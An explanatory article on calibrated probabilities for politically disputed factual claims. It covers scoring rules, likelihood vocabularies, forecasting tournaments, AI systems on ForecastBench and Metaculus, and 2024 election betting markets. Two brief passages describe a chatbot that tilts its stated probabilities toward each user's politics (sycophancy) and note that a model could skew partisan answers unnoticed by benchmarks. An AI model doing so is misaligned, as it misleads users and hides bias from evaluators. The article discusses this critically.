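# Stating calibrated probabilities on politically disputed factual claims

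## What it means to put a probability on a disputed claim

A probability forecast gives a number for how likely a claim is to be true, such as a 70% chance that it will rain tomorrow. Meteorologists have issued and scored such forecasts for decades. US intelligence agencies and the United Nations' climate panel officially define words like "likely" as ranges of probability. The same method could be used for disputed empirical claims. These are claims about facts, not values, on which political camps disagree, such as whether crime is rising, whether a minimum wage cost jobs, or how a pandemic began. People now ask AI chatbots about these claims, and the companies that build the chatbots have to decide what form the answers should take.

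A chatbot asked whether the virus behind COVID-19 escaped from a laboratory can decline to answer. It can also set out the evidence on each side without weighing it, though the reader may have asked because they couldn't weigh it themselves. It can call one origin "likely", or it can give a percentage, such as 30% for a laboratory escape (an invented figure). Giving a percentage commits the chatbot to the most. Anyone could score the estimate if the truth came out, and people on either side of the dispute can object to it now.

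### Credence and frequency

A 30% probability that the virus escaped from a laboratory is a credence, which is a degree of belief stated as a number from 0 to 100%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) gives the classic definition, which comes from the mathematician Bruno de Finetti and uses bets. Your credence is 30% if 30 cents is the price at which you would either buy or sell a ticket that pays a dollar if the virus escaped from a laboratory and nothing if it did not. A long-run frequency describes a series of events, such as the share of heads in ten thousand tosses. The 30% cannot be a frequency because the virus emerged only once, and it either came from a laboratory or did not.

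Some theorists accept only frequencies as probabilities. Richard von Mises, who defined probability as the limiting frequency in an endless series of trials, held that the phrase "probability of death", applied to a single person, "has no meaning at all for us". An insurer can count deaths among men of 41, but any one man also belongs to other groups, such as non-smokers or the residents of his town, and each group has its own death rate. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. It is severe for pandemics, where one could count all past pandemics, all outbreaks of coronaviruses, or all outbreaks in cities with a virus laboratory.

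The strict frequency view also has awkward results. If probabilities are just observed frequencies, a fair coin tossed once and then melted down had a probability of heads of either 0 or 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that if probabilities are instead limits of frequencies in endless series, as von Mises held, even a group of a million people has no probability of death, just as a single person has none.

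Scott Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, published on his blog Astral Codex Ten, gives a practical reply. It argues that everyone already accepts "unlikely" and "very unlikely" as meaningful for one-off events, and that a percentage is a more precise way to say the same thing. Alexander then points to Samotsvety, a team of forecasters who sell estimates on events that will happen once or not at all. He writes that things they give a 17% chance happen about 17% of the time, and that a client who replaced their estimates with random numbers would make worse decisions. If a critic still refuses to call these numbers probabilities, Alexander offers to call them "shmrobabilities" and keep using them the same way.

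I find no good answer to this where the forecaster has a record on similar questions.

A forecaster's track record on one kind of question may not carry over to another. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay in AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor imagine a forecaster with an excellent record on elections who announces, without evidence, that aliens will land within a year. Nobody should believe this forecast, because skill at predicting elections is little evidence of skill at predicting alien landings. Narayanan and Kapoor are criticizing forecasts of human extinction, which has almost no reference class of similar events, and they grant that track records have proved "invaluable" in geopolitics. Disputed political claims fall between these extremes, and some have more comparable cases than others.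 Governments have raised minimum wages many times, but few pandemics have a known origin.

### Scoring a stated probability

A forecaster's track record can be good in two ways, calibration and discrimination. Calibration means that stated probabilities match frequencies, so about 70% of the claims the forecaster gives a 70% probability turn out true. Discrimination means that the forecaster gives higher probabilities to claims that turn out true than to claims that turn out false.

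The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, is sensitive to both. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the claim is true, 0 if false), averaged over questions, and lower is better. Someone who states 70% scores (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09 if the claim is true and (0 − 0.7)² = 0.49 if it is false. (Some authors add up the gaps for "true" and "false" separately, which doubles every figure.)

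Brier observed that forecasters could not "game" his score, as *Classifier Calibration* (2021) recounts. The reason takes two lines. Suppose a forecaster believes a claim with probability *p* but states *q*. The score they should expect is

$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2$$
$$= (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The forecaster has no control over the term *p*(1 − *p*), and the other term is zero only when *q* equals *p*. A forecaster who believes 70% and says so has an expected score of 0.21. Stating 90% raises it to 0.25, and stating 100% raises it to 0.30. The forecaster therefore does best, on average, by stating the probability they believe. Statisticians call a rule with this property a proper scoring rule.

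Other plausible scoring rules don't reward honest forecasts. If Brier had used the gap between forecast and outcome instead of its square, a forecaster who believed a claim was 70% likely to be true would expect a penalty of 0.42 for saying 70% but only 0.30 for saying 100%. Counting right and wrong calls is little better because, as *Evaluating probabilistic classifiers* (2020) notes, the score then depends only on which side of 50% the forecast falls, so a forecaster would get the same credit for 51% as for 99%.

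Calibration alone is easy to achieve. If 40 of 100 disputed claims are true, a forecaster who says 40% every time is perfectly calibrated and has an average Brier score of 0.24, but nobody learns from these answers which claims to believe. A second forecaster gives 70% to fifty of the claims, of which 35 are true, and 10% to the other fifty, of which 5 are true. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated but has a better Brier score, 0.15.

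*Calibration in Context* (Resin, 2026) sets out the standard way to split such a score: miscalibration, minus discrimination, plus the uncertainty in the questions. The score is 0 − 0.09 + 0.24 for the forecaster who sorts the claims and 0 − 0 + 0.24 for the one who repeats the base rate. Resin also shows that calibration alone can be misleading. One published method of adjusting image classifiers cut their miscalibration by more than 90% on a standard image set, but their accuracy fell from 77.5% to 48.3%.

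If half of all disputed claims are true, a chatbot that answers "50%" to every one is perfectly calibrated. But its answers are no more useful than refusals, because they don't help readers tell the true claims from the false ones. Political pressure can push a chatbot toward answering this way.

### Questions with and without an outcome

A claim must be specific enough to have a clear outcome before we can put a probability on it. "Crime is up" is too vague because it doesn't specify which crimes, where, since when, whether the measure is a count or a rate per head, or whether to use crimes that police record or crimes that people report in surveys. Two people can disagree about whether "crime is up" even if they agree about every precise version of the claim. "The FBI's published murder rate for the United States will be higher for 2026 than for 2025" can have a probability, because both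 camps can tell in advance what would make it true. Similarly, *Analytic Standards* (2015), the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's rules for US intelligence analysts, states that judgments should address "the likelihood, timing, and nature of the outcome", partly so that someone can check them later.

Even precise claims differ in whether they will ever be checked. The murder-rate claim will resolve, meaning it will eventually have an agreed answer against which people can score forecasts. Elections also resolve, and the Brier score works as intended for questions like these.

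There is no agreement on how COVID-19 originated. The question has a true answer, and a document or a virus sample could still settle it, but until then nobody can score the accuracy of a probability assigned to it. Critics can examine the reasoning behind the number or check how well its author has done on questions that did resolve, though skill on those questions may not carry over to this one.

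Claims about policy effects are harder to check because nobody observes the effects directly. Suppose a state raises its minimum wage and employment falls the next year. The effect of the increase is the difference between actual employment and what employment would have been without the increase, which no dataset records. A forecaster can score well on "employment will fall if the wage goes up" by foreseeing a recession. That is a conditional forecast, which gives the probability of an outcome given some event, whatever the reason the two occur together. The political argument is about a causal forecast, which estimates the difference the policy itself makes. A single probability that the policy reduced employment also treats the loss of ten jobs and the loss of a hundred thousand alike. An effect-size distribution, which states how probable each possible size of the effect is, is a better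 summary.

### Words that stand for numbers

Most institutions that deal in uncertain claims have preferred words to percentages, but people can take the same words to mean very different odds. In March 1951, a US National Intelligence Estimate called a Soviet-bloc attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who sat on the board that approved the text, recounts in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a State Department official asked him what odds the phrase meant. Kent had meant about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack, while the official had assumed far lower odds. Kent then asked his colleagues on the board, who had agreed to the phrase, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

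Kent's remedy was a table that tied phrases to ranges of odds. He first tried eleven grades, decided that the evidence could not support such fine distinctions, and settled on five. In January 1976 the US Defense Intelligence Agency experimented with plain percentages in two of its main product lines, according to a history on the CIA's website. The current US rules, Intelligence Community Directive 203, again pair words with ranges. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) sets out the climate panel's scale.

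| ODNI term | Range | Mastrandrea and colleagues' term | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% | Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% | Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% | Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% | About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Likely | 55–80% | Likely | 66–100% |
| Very likely | 80–95% | Very likely | 90–100% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% | Virtually certain | 99–100% |

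Intelligence analysts call a claim with a probability of 60% "likely", while climate scientists call it "about as likely as not". The climate panel's bands also overlap, so its "likely" covers everything from 66% to 100%. A reader who sees the word in a chatbot's answer doesn't have either set of definitions at hand, and it is also unclear what probability the word corresponds to when a language model uses it.

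Both institutions separate how likely a claim is from how good the evidence is. To avoid confusion, ODNI forbids analysts to state an event's likelihood in the same sentence as their confidence in the basis for that judgment. Mastrandrea and colleagues grade confidence on a five-level scale, from "very low" to "very high", based on the quality of the evidence and on how far the evidence and the experts agree. They write that these levels "should not be interpreted probabilistically". They also say that authors should give a full probability distribution when the evidence is good enough, but should describe the evidence without giving a probability when scientists understand a process poorly.

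Two equal probabilities can differ in how much new evidence should change them. Suppose you know that one coin is fair, while another may have any bias, and you consider every bias equally probable. Your credence in heads is 50% for both. If each coin then lands heads eight times in ten tosses, your credence that the next toss will be heads should stay at 50% for the fair coin but rise to 75% for the other.

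Lohn (2026) uses a die in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* to show that an expert who gives a single probability may mean any of three things. If you have seen three of the die's six faces, one with a star and two blank, the chance of rolling a star, judging by those faces, is 1/3. The evidence positively supports only 1/6, since you know of one star, but it allows for as much as 4/6, since the three hidden faces could all have stars.

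Writers disagree about whether to use 50% to express ignorance. Alexander holds that someone who knows nothing about a claim should say 50%, and that a listener who cares how much knowledge is behind the number can ask. Mastrandrea and colleagues say "about as likely as not" must not be used to express a lack of knowledge. Their rule seems safer for short answers on heated subjects, where many readers will take 50% to mean that experts have weighed the evidence and found it balanced.

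The official systems work less well in practice than intended. The 2007 version of the US directive did not define confidence levels, and National Intelligence University researchers say this led analysts and agencies to use the term inconsistently. *Confident, likely, or both*, a study of the climate panel's special reports, notes similar criticism of the panel's framework, including that the differences between its scales remain unclear. A former analyst recalls in The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence Reform Should Include an Updated Probability Yardstick* that only a tiny percentage of the thousands of assessments he or she wrote and edited used the directive's scale. That is one person's memory, but it fits Kent's account of colleagues who laughed at his table.

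### False precision and political offence

One of those colleagues accused Kent of trying to give language "a bogus precision". This is now called false precision, which means stating a number more exactly than the evidence allows. Narayanan and Kapoor call subjective probabilities "feelings dressed up as numbers". They worry that because probabilities usually come from a grounded method, people trust a guess more than they should when it is stated as a number. They cite a tournament on existential risks in which participants spent months trying to persuade one another. Afterwards, the median AI expert put the risk of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster (a person chosen for a top record in forecasting tournaments) put it at 0.38%. Alexander answers that vague words discard information that good forecasters have. For questions that resolve, researchers can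 use data to settle this disagreement, and they have used forecasting tournaments to test whether exact percentages carry information that rounded ones lose.

The other worry is that a probability will cause political offence. Any figure above or below 50% implies that one camp is probably wrong about a question it cares about, and 50% will annoy everyone who thinks the evidence is lopsided. ODNI tells analysts not to shape their judgments for a particular audience and not to avoid difficult judgments to reduce the risk of being wrong. Such rules do not keep politics out of the wording. *Uncertainty* (2022), a book chapter on the climate panel, describes how the panel's calibrated language has been used cynically as a diplomatic tool in the meetings that adopt its reports.

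Because a chatbot answers each person separately, it could give each camp a number closer to the one that camp hopes for, which a published report can't do. Researchers call this sycophancy, the tendency of a model to shift its answer towards what the user seems to believe or want. Neither number would then express a credence, and the chatbot would avoid offending the two camps only as long as they didn't compare answers.

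## Political forecasting tournaments, from experts to AI systems

In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that respected analysts disagreed deeply about how the Cold War was going, and he began to wonder what their expertise was worth. To find out, he collected political and economic predictions from a growing range of experts and waited for events to confirm or refute them (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). He published the results in 2005 as *Expert Political Judgment*, after about two decades of collecting predictions.

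Tetlock collected tens of thousands of forecasts from hundreds of people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. A typical question had three possible answers, such as a country's growth rate rising, falling or staying about the same, and the expert divided 100% among them. Tetlock compared the experts with a chimpanzee throwing darts at the answers, which amounts to giving each a one-third chance. Harford writes that the experts were "barely more predictive" than the chimps. They also did little better than well-read people forecasting outside their own field, and worse than crude rules such as assuming that the latest trend would continue.

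Experts on the left and right forecast about equally poorly. Their thinking style mattered more than their politics. Borrowing Isaiah Berlin's terms, Tetlock distinguished hedgehogs, who explained most events with a single theory, from foxes, who drew on several theories and trusted none of them very far. Hedgehogs made bolder forecasts, which failed more often. They did worst on long-range questions within their own specialty, perhaps because there they could build the most convincing case for what they already thought. Foxes had better calibration and discrimination, though statistical models still beat them.

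For someone who wants a probability for a disputed claim, it helps to know how an expert reasons, though a reader can rarely see that from a confident answer. Working out which camp has the better experts helps little.

### The Good Judgment Project

In 2011 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, began a four-year tournament in which university teams forecast world events. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the winning team, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited thousands of volunteers over the internet.

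The project also included experiments in which the researchers randomly assigned volunteers to work alone or in teams, and gave some of them a short training in probability. The training taught people to start from a base rate (how often similar things have happened before), average several estimates, and watch for common biases. Training and teamwork each improved Brier scores. At the end of each year the researchers moved the best performers into elite teams and called them superforecasters. These people mostly stayed ahead the following year, when their scores should have slipped back towards the average if they had merely been lucky.

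The project then combined individual forecasts into one. It gave more weight to people with good records and recent updates, and moved the resulting average further from 50%. The last step accounts for forecasters having different evidence. Suppose three people start at 50%, and each finds a different, independent piece of evidence that moves them to 70%. Their average is 70%, but someone who had all three pieces would multiply the odds, 7/3 × 7/3 × 7/3, and arrive at about 93%. If all three had read the same newspaper article, the right answer would still be 70%. On politically disputed claims, people in the same camp often rely on the same sources, so the adjustment could easily move the average too far from 50%.

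Good Judgment, the project's commercial successor, cites these trials in *Not So Fast* as the strongest randomized evidence it knows of that teams outperform individuals. The company sells superforecasters' estimates, so it has an interest in that conclusion, but the random assignment makes the trials good evidence regardless. The company still admits people to the group by track record. According to Hatch, in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting*, candidates must answer at least 100 questions on its public site to be considered.

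### What rounding costs

The tournament also gave researchers the data to test the charge of false precision. In *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, Jeffrey Friedman and colleagues (2018) rounded hundreds of thousands of the project's forecasts to coarser categories, including ones that match the words US intelligence analysts use, and scored them again. Rounding consistently made the forecasts less accurate, which would not have happened if the exact percentages had been noise. The loss of accuracy did not depend on extreme probabilities or on questions that were about to resolve.

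The Brier score gives a rough measure of such a loss, since misstating a belief worsens the score, on average, by the square of the gap between the believed and stated probabilities. The US intelligence term "likely" covers 55% to 80%, with a midpoint of 67.5%. A well-calibrated forecaster who believes 80% but whose forecast is recorded at the midpoint loses 0.016. If beliefs are spread evenly over the range, the average loss is 0.25²/12, or about 0.005. Rounding to the nearest ten percentage points loses only 0.1²/12 on average, or about 0.0008. By this arithmetic, a chatbot that answered "about 70%" when it could have answered "72%" would lose almost nothing, while one that answered "likely" would lose several times more.

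Friedman and colleagues' result is good evidence against the charge of bogus precision that Sherman Kent's colleague made, at least for forecasters with this much practice. It doesn't address Narayanan and Kapoor's complaint about extinction forecasts, because nobody can run the test on questions that never resolve.

### Wishful forecasts

Tetlock found that neither camp has the better experts, but each camp's experts could still err in its favour. Ordinary voters do err this way. In *When Prophecy Bends*, Donald Granberg and Edward Brent (1983) examined surveys from eight US presidential elections and found that people usually expected their preferred candidate to win, though both sides can't be right. Surveys alone can't show that the preference caused the expectation, since some people may come to prefer whoever looks likely to win, and friends tend to share both preferences and news.

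Paying people to answer accurately removes part of the partisan bias in their answers. In *Partisan Bias in Factual Beliefs about Politics*, John Bullock, Alan Gerber and colleagues (2015) asked Democrats and Republicans factual questions that tend to divide the parties. Small payments for correct answers narrowed the gap, and it shrank further when the researchers also paid people a little for admitting that they didn't know. Some of the original gap therefore came from people answering to support their party, and some from people who didn't know the answer and gave their party's. A tournament with a proper scoring rule likewise rewards accuracy and lets an unsure forecaster stay near 50%.

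In *The Wisdom of Partisan Crowds*, Joshua Becker, Ethan Porter and Damon Centola (2019) found that people can improve one another's estimates of politically charged quantities even in groups drawn from a single party. Participants made an estimate, saw their peers' average, and could then revise. The estimates became more accurate, and the two parties moved closer together. Participants saw only numbers, not arguments, so the result may not carry over to a partisan comment thread.

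Harford reports that Tetlock, Mellers and Hal Arkes found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarization, presumably because forecasting well requires an open mind. Trained forecasters may still have a partisan lean, however. A high average score over hundreds of questions can hide it, because most of the questions have nothing to do with party.

### AI systems on ForecastBench

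Testing a language model on past events is difficult because it may have read what happened. *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using only questions about the future. The Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock, runs the benchmark and releases a new set of questions every two weeks. Half are dataset questions, which a program writes from templates, such as whether the number of protests in Niger will rise by at least 10% by a given date. Forecasters answer each of these for up to eight dates, between a week and ten years away. The other half are market questions, taken from prediction markets such as Polymarket and forecasting platforms such as Metaculus.

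Some questions take ten years to resolve, and many market questions take months. In the original design, Karger and colleagues scored forecasts on unresolved market questions by their distance from the platform's latest crowd estimate. This is a sensible stopgap until a question resolves, but if it never does, the score would only measure agreement with the crowd.

In July 2024 the institute gave 200 of the questions to superforecasters and to members of the public. The best models of the time, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4 Turbo, did about as well as the median member of the public and clearly worse than the superforecasters. By early 2026 the superforecasters' lead had shrunk to 0.017 Brier points. In *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters*, Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds estimated that this gap equaled about a year of progress and projected parity for November 2026,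 with a range from January 2026 to November 2027. In a survey the institute published in February, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the benchmark's human score by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of the public by 2033.

AI systems matched superforecasters in July 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* lists systems from the startup Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind as statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, collects forecasts from several models, and uses another model to combine them. It was also the first AI system to rank above the superforecaster median on market questions.

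The test against the hypothesis of equal accuracy gave a *p*-value of 0.41 for Cassi and between 0.14 and 0.16 for the xAI and DeepMind systems. "Indistinguishable" here means that the data are consistent with equal accuracy, but also with a modest lead for either the humans or the AI systems.

By October the scores were closer still. Harford gives 68.9 for the typical superforecaster and 68.8 for the best specialized AI systems, on an index where a forecaster who is always certain and always right scores 100, and one who always answers 50% scores 50. Ordinary people averaged 62.8, and general-purpose models without special tuning scored a little over 61. Harford considers 68.9 much better than guessing but far from perfect foresight. A forecaster could score 68.9 by giving 68.9% to every event that happened and 31.1% to every event that didn't.

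### Objections to the comparison

Good Judgment's main complaint is that the institute compared improving models with human forecasts collected once, two years earlier. The humans and the current models answered no questions in common. The institute adjusts for the difficulty of each set, and acknowledges that this "relies on a statistical extrapolation that grows less reliable over time". The superforecasters also worked largely alone and hardly updated their forecasts, although teamwork and updating had helped make them accurate in the original project.

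The human sample was also small. In *The Copier Line*, the pseudonymous forum analyst Dominus (2026) counts 39 superforecasters who forecast on a single day, and only 57 of their market questions had resolved by August 2026. The result that an AI system now ranks higher on market questions rests on those 57. New systems also enter every two weeks, so some will score well by luck. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes one superforecaster who made this point in the February survey: "given enough evaluations, eventually one will fall under this mark by chance."

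Good Judgment also suspects that some models copy market prices, because an earlier model's forecasts correlated 0.994 with the prices it had been shown, which the human forecasters also saw.

Its own evidence that superforecasters remain ahead is weaker. It cites a Financial Times test on US interest-rate decisions, in which an AI system did no better than the market. Before the September 2025 rate cut, the superforecasters had held the probability of a cut at 100%, while the market stood in the low 90s and the AI had wavered below 90%. But a forecast of 92% loses only 0.0064 Brier points when the event happens, and a forecaster who says 100% too readily will score well until the first miss.

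The obvious remedy is to have humans and AI systems answer the same questions at the same time. Hatch, who argues for this, says Good Judgment has an open invitation to the leading AI companies, but none has accepted. The institute planned a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. It was still gathering human forecasts in mid-October, and no results seem to have appeared by early December.

### The same questions at the same time

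Metaculus already runs a contest of this kind. In its spring 2026 round, it put 99 questions to AI systems, which it calls bots, and to ten "Pros", people it selects for their records on its platform. The Pros had three days for each question and could see and discuss one another's forecasts. The bots answered in the last hour and a half, without seeing the Pros' forecasts. Metaculus picked the ten best bots by their results on other questions, so that luck on the 99 questions could not get a bot onto the team, and combined each side's forecasts into a single team forecast.

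On a yes-or-no question that resolves "yes", the bots' score against the Pros is

$$100 \times \ln\left(\frac{\text{bots' probability}}{\text{Pros' probability}}\right)$$

A negative score means that the Pros did better. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, gives the whole series.

| Round | Bots' average score against Pros | Significant lead for Pros? |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
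| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The bots would score −20 if they gave 57% to events that happened whenever the Pros gave them 70%. They would score −0.26 if they gave 69.8%. The summer result was close to a tie (*p* = 0.935). Individual Pros fared a little better, with four of the ten beating every bot, down from nine in the spring. Adding more bots did not help, as a team of all 274 scored −12.08.

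Several of Good Judgment's objections don't apply to this contest, because both sides faced the same questions and the humans could confer. Hatch correctly replies that Metaculus Pros are not superforecasters, but it would be odd if the bots had caught up with one group of elite forecasters and remained far behind the other.

The forecaster Robert de Neufville wrote in 2025 that the best language models could not compete with the best humans on social and political questions. He reversed that view in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), where he discloses that he now works with an AI forecasting company. He argues that people often use judgment in place of research they lack the time to do, while an AI system can do in half an hour what would take him a week. For one question, the company's system read election results in Amharic on the website of Ethiopia's election board.

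By late 2026, the best AI systems forecast about as well as the best people on questions like these. The remaining disagreement is about a small gap, and nobody knows whether the AI systems or the people are ahead.

### Which disputed claims the tests leave out

The kind of question asked is a more serious limit. Metaculus asked how many vehicles Tesla would deliver in a quarter and what Americans would pay for petrol in April. Good Judgment scorns two of ForecastBench's market questions, which asked whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo and whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record. It argues that its own clients bring messier problems, where data are sparse and someone first has to work out what to ask.

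The July question shows that these tests can cover a politically divisive subject without covering the claims in dispute. People on both sides of the climate debate can read the same temperature record, but they disagree about how much of the warming humans caused and what a given policy would do about it, and no database will ever settle either question. ForecastBench could easily include a question about next year's murder rate, but not one about the effect of a minimum wage or the origin of COVID-19.

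Some habits that serve forecasters well have no obvious use outside forecasting tests. In the spring round, 67% of the yes-or-no questions resolved "no", and Metaculus reminds its own bots in their prompt that good forecasters lean towards the status quo because the world usually changes slowly. A question about how a pandemic began has no status quo to lean towards. Many test questions are also close to settled. Dominus finds that about half of ForecastBench's market questions have a price within five percentage points of 0 or 100%, whereas a claim that political camps still dispute will often be further from certainty.

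The institute planned to add quantile questions, which ask for a range of values, in autumn 2026. Numeric questions already made up 31% of Metaculus's spring set. Both kinds of question train and test the skill of stating a distribution, but only for quantities that somebody will publish, such as the unemployment rate, so they still leave out the effects of policies.

Alexander (2026) writes in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI systems now match top humans on traditional questions, and that the field's next problem is to learn how fast that success decays on other kinds. Models from about a year earlier did significantly worse on conditional questions. The contests also question models with no user in the conversation, so they can't detect whether a model's probabilities shift with the user's politics. ForecastBench sorts its rankings by type of question and by whether the question has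 resolved, so a model could skew its answers on every partisan topic and still finish near the top by forecasting well on topics such as protests in Niger and share prices.

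## Betting markets on the 2024 US presidential election

A chatbot could quote an election probability from a prediction market instead of estimating its own. A prediction market is an exchange where people bet on events by trading contracts with one another. Three such exchanges covered the 2024 race between Donald Trump and Kamala Harris. Polymarket, the largest, ran offshore on a blockchain. Kalshi is a US exchange regulated by the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), and PredictIt is a small academic exchange.

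### From a price to a probability

A standard contract works like de Finetti's ticket, paying $1 if a stated event happens and nothing otherwise. If a Trump contract trades at 60 cents, someone who thinks he has a 65% chance of winning expects to gain 5 cents by buying it, while someone who thinks his chance is 55% expects to gain 5 cents by selling it. The price settles where buying and selling balance, and people commonly read 60 cents as a 60% probability.

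Whether the price matches what traders believe on average depends on how much each of them stakes. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, work through a simple case where the two do match. Their traders value each doubling of their wealth equally. If the price is π, a trader with wealth *y* who believes the probability is *q* buys

$$x = y\,\frac{q-\pi}{\pi(1-\pi)}$$

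contracts, where a negative number means selling. Purchases must equal sales, so these amounts add up to zero, which happens only when π is the average belief weighted by wealth. A trader with a thousand times the money has a thousand times the influence.

The market price can be far from traders' average belief when traders are more willing to take risks. Manski's *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (2006) considers traders who don't mind risk at all and so stake everything they have. At a price of 60 cents, the two sides balance only if 60% of the money belongs to people who think the event is more than 60% likely. Those people could be certain of it or barely above 60%, and the rest could be anywhere below. The average belief could therefore be as low as 36% or as high as 84%. Wolfers and Zitzewitz find that with more ordinary attitudes to risk, and beliefs that don't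 differ too widely, the price is usually within a percentage point of the average belief. The gap is largest for very likely and very unlikely events.

Fees, betting limits and long waits also keep prices from matching traders' beliefs. Until April 2025, Kalshi charged anyone who accepted an offer about 1.75 cents on a 50-cent contract, so a trader who put the probability at 51% had no reason to buy at 50 cents. PredictIt capped each trader at $850 per contract, so a trader who knew a price was wrong could do little to correct it. Long waits matter because a trader's money could earn interest elsewhere. At 5% interest, a dollar paid in a year is worth about 95 cents today, so even someone certain of an event won't pay more than that. For the same reason, no one will pay 97 cents to bet against an event that is certain not to happen, so a worthless contract can stay at 3 cents for months.

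### Prices and forecasts in autumn 2024

Through the autumn, traders priced Trump 5 to 10 percentage points above the leading statistical forecasts, which rely mainly on polls. Over the last month, his price averaged 59.5 cents on Polymarket, about 57 on Kalshi and 53 on PredictIt, while three well-known models put his chance at 50% or 51%. Trump won the election. Crane and Strumpf (2026) calculated daily Brier scores for these markets and models in *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets*.

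| Source | National race | 7 battleground states | 19 Senate races | 24 House districts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Polymarket | 0.166 | 0.167 | 0.090 | 0.229 (16 districts) |
| Kalshi | 0.185 | 0.182 | 0.090 | 0.241 |
| PredictIt | 0.219 | – | – | – |
| Silver Bulletin | 0.241 | – | – | – |
| FiveThirtyEight | 0.252 | 0.230 | 0.094 | 0.192 |
| The Economist | 0.252 | 0.213 | 0.108 | – |

The wide gap in the national column comes from a single event. A forecaster who gave Trump a 59.5% chance every day would score 0.164 if he won and 0.354 if he lost, while one who said 50% would score 0.25 either way. The thirty daily scores therefore show almost nothing beyond the fact that traders leaned towards the eventual winner. The battleground states add little more evidence, because Trump won all seven and polling errors tend to run in the same direction across similar states.

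Kalshi and FiveThirtyEight were nearly tied on the Senate races, where the results varied more, but FiveThirtyEight did clearly better on the House districts. Crane and Strumpf note that traders put only $236,000 into Kalshi's House contracts, which opened six days before the election, but they acknowledge that the sample is too small to tell whether thin trading or just a bad week explains the result. They also report that Sethi and colleagues found that some statistical models beat a prediction market in the less visible races of 2024.

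One correct call is weak evidence about calibration. Suppose one person gave Trump a 60% chance of winning and another gave him 50%. His victory was 1.2 times as probable under the first view (a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.5), so someone who had found the two views equally credible should now assign the first a probability of about 55%. If 60% were the right figure for every such election, it would take about 150 elections, or 600 years, before the evidence typically favoured 60% over 50% by 20 to 1. Forecasters can build a record faster only by scoring many separate races.

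### The French trader

A French trader may account for part of Polymarket's high price for Trump. The Block reports that he had spent more than $45 million through four accounts on bets that Trump would win. DL News' *Are Polymarket and Kalshi as reliable as they say?* reports that he held over 20% of the contracts on a Trump victory at one point, while the largest holder of Harris contracts had 7%.

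Some observers suspected that the trader, who called himself Théo, was buying to make Trump look like the likely winner. The economist Rajiv Sethi suggested manipulation to the Wall Street Journal but withdrew the suggestion two weeks later, once the trader's identity and motive were known. Théo told the same newspaper, "My intent is just making money" (Fortune, 2024). Polymarket's own investigation found no evidence of manipulation.

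His later behaviour fits a profit motive. He thought that polls were missing Trump supporters who wouldn't admit their choice, and according to The Free Press, he paid for a private YouGov poll asking people in three swing states how they expected their neighbours to vote. He had already wagered $30 million, and after seeing the results he bet more, eventually using 11 accounts. Marginal Revolution's *Prediction Markets for the Win* (2024) puts his expected profit at almost $50 million. It argues that he made prices more accurate, and that a manipulator would struggle to profit because selling a position that large would push the price back down.

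The second argument holds for manipulators who want money, but not for someone willing to lose $30 million for a headline. The price moved "towards accuracy" only in the sense that it moved towards the candidate who won, and it would have moved just as far if Théo had been equally confident in a bad poll.

Nobody knows how far he moved Polymarket's price for Trump. It averaged 2.4 cents above Kalshi's, but his effect could have been larger than that gap, because traders on other exchanges could see Polymarket's price and copy it. Aktuğ and Torul (2026) studied nine betting platforms during the race and attributed nearly 85% of price discovery, roughly the process by which new information enters prices, to Polymarket and the British exchange Betfair.

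### How well the exchanges agreed

*Prediction Markets?* (Clinton and Huang, 2025) examined more than 2,500 political contracts from the last five weeks of the campaign on Polymarket, Kalshi, PredictIt and the Iowa Electronic Markets. Traders had put over $2 billion into them. The price correctly predicted the outcome, by being above 50 cents for events that happened and below 50 cents for those that didn't, in 93% of PredictIt's contracts, 78% of Kalshi's and 67% of Polymarket's.

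But the exchanges listed different contracts. Kalshi and especially Polymarket offered bets on details such as the exact winning margin or whether a candidate would say a particular word in a speech. Once Clinton and Huang accounted for this, Kalshi and Polymarket no longer differed significantly in accuracy, though PredictIt remained more accurate, according to Good Authority's *The perils of election prediction markets* (2025). Contracts with more trading were no more accurate than others of the same type, which is evidence against thin trading as the cause of Kalshi's poor House scores.

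A Kalshi spokesman told DL News that the study "completely misunderstands prediction markets". He said the right test is calibration, and that Kalshi is "almost perfectly accurate" by that measure. His objection to the percentages is reasonable, because if every contract on a perfectly calibrated exchange cost 67 cents, the favored outcome would still fail to happen about a third of the time.

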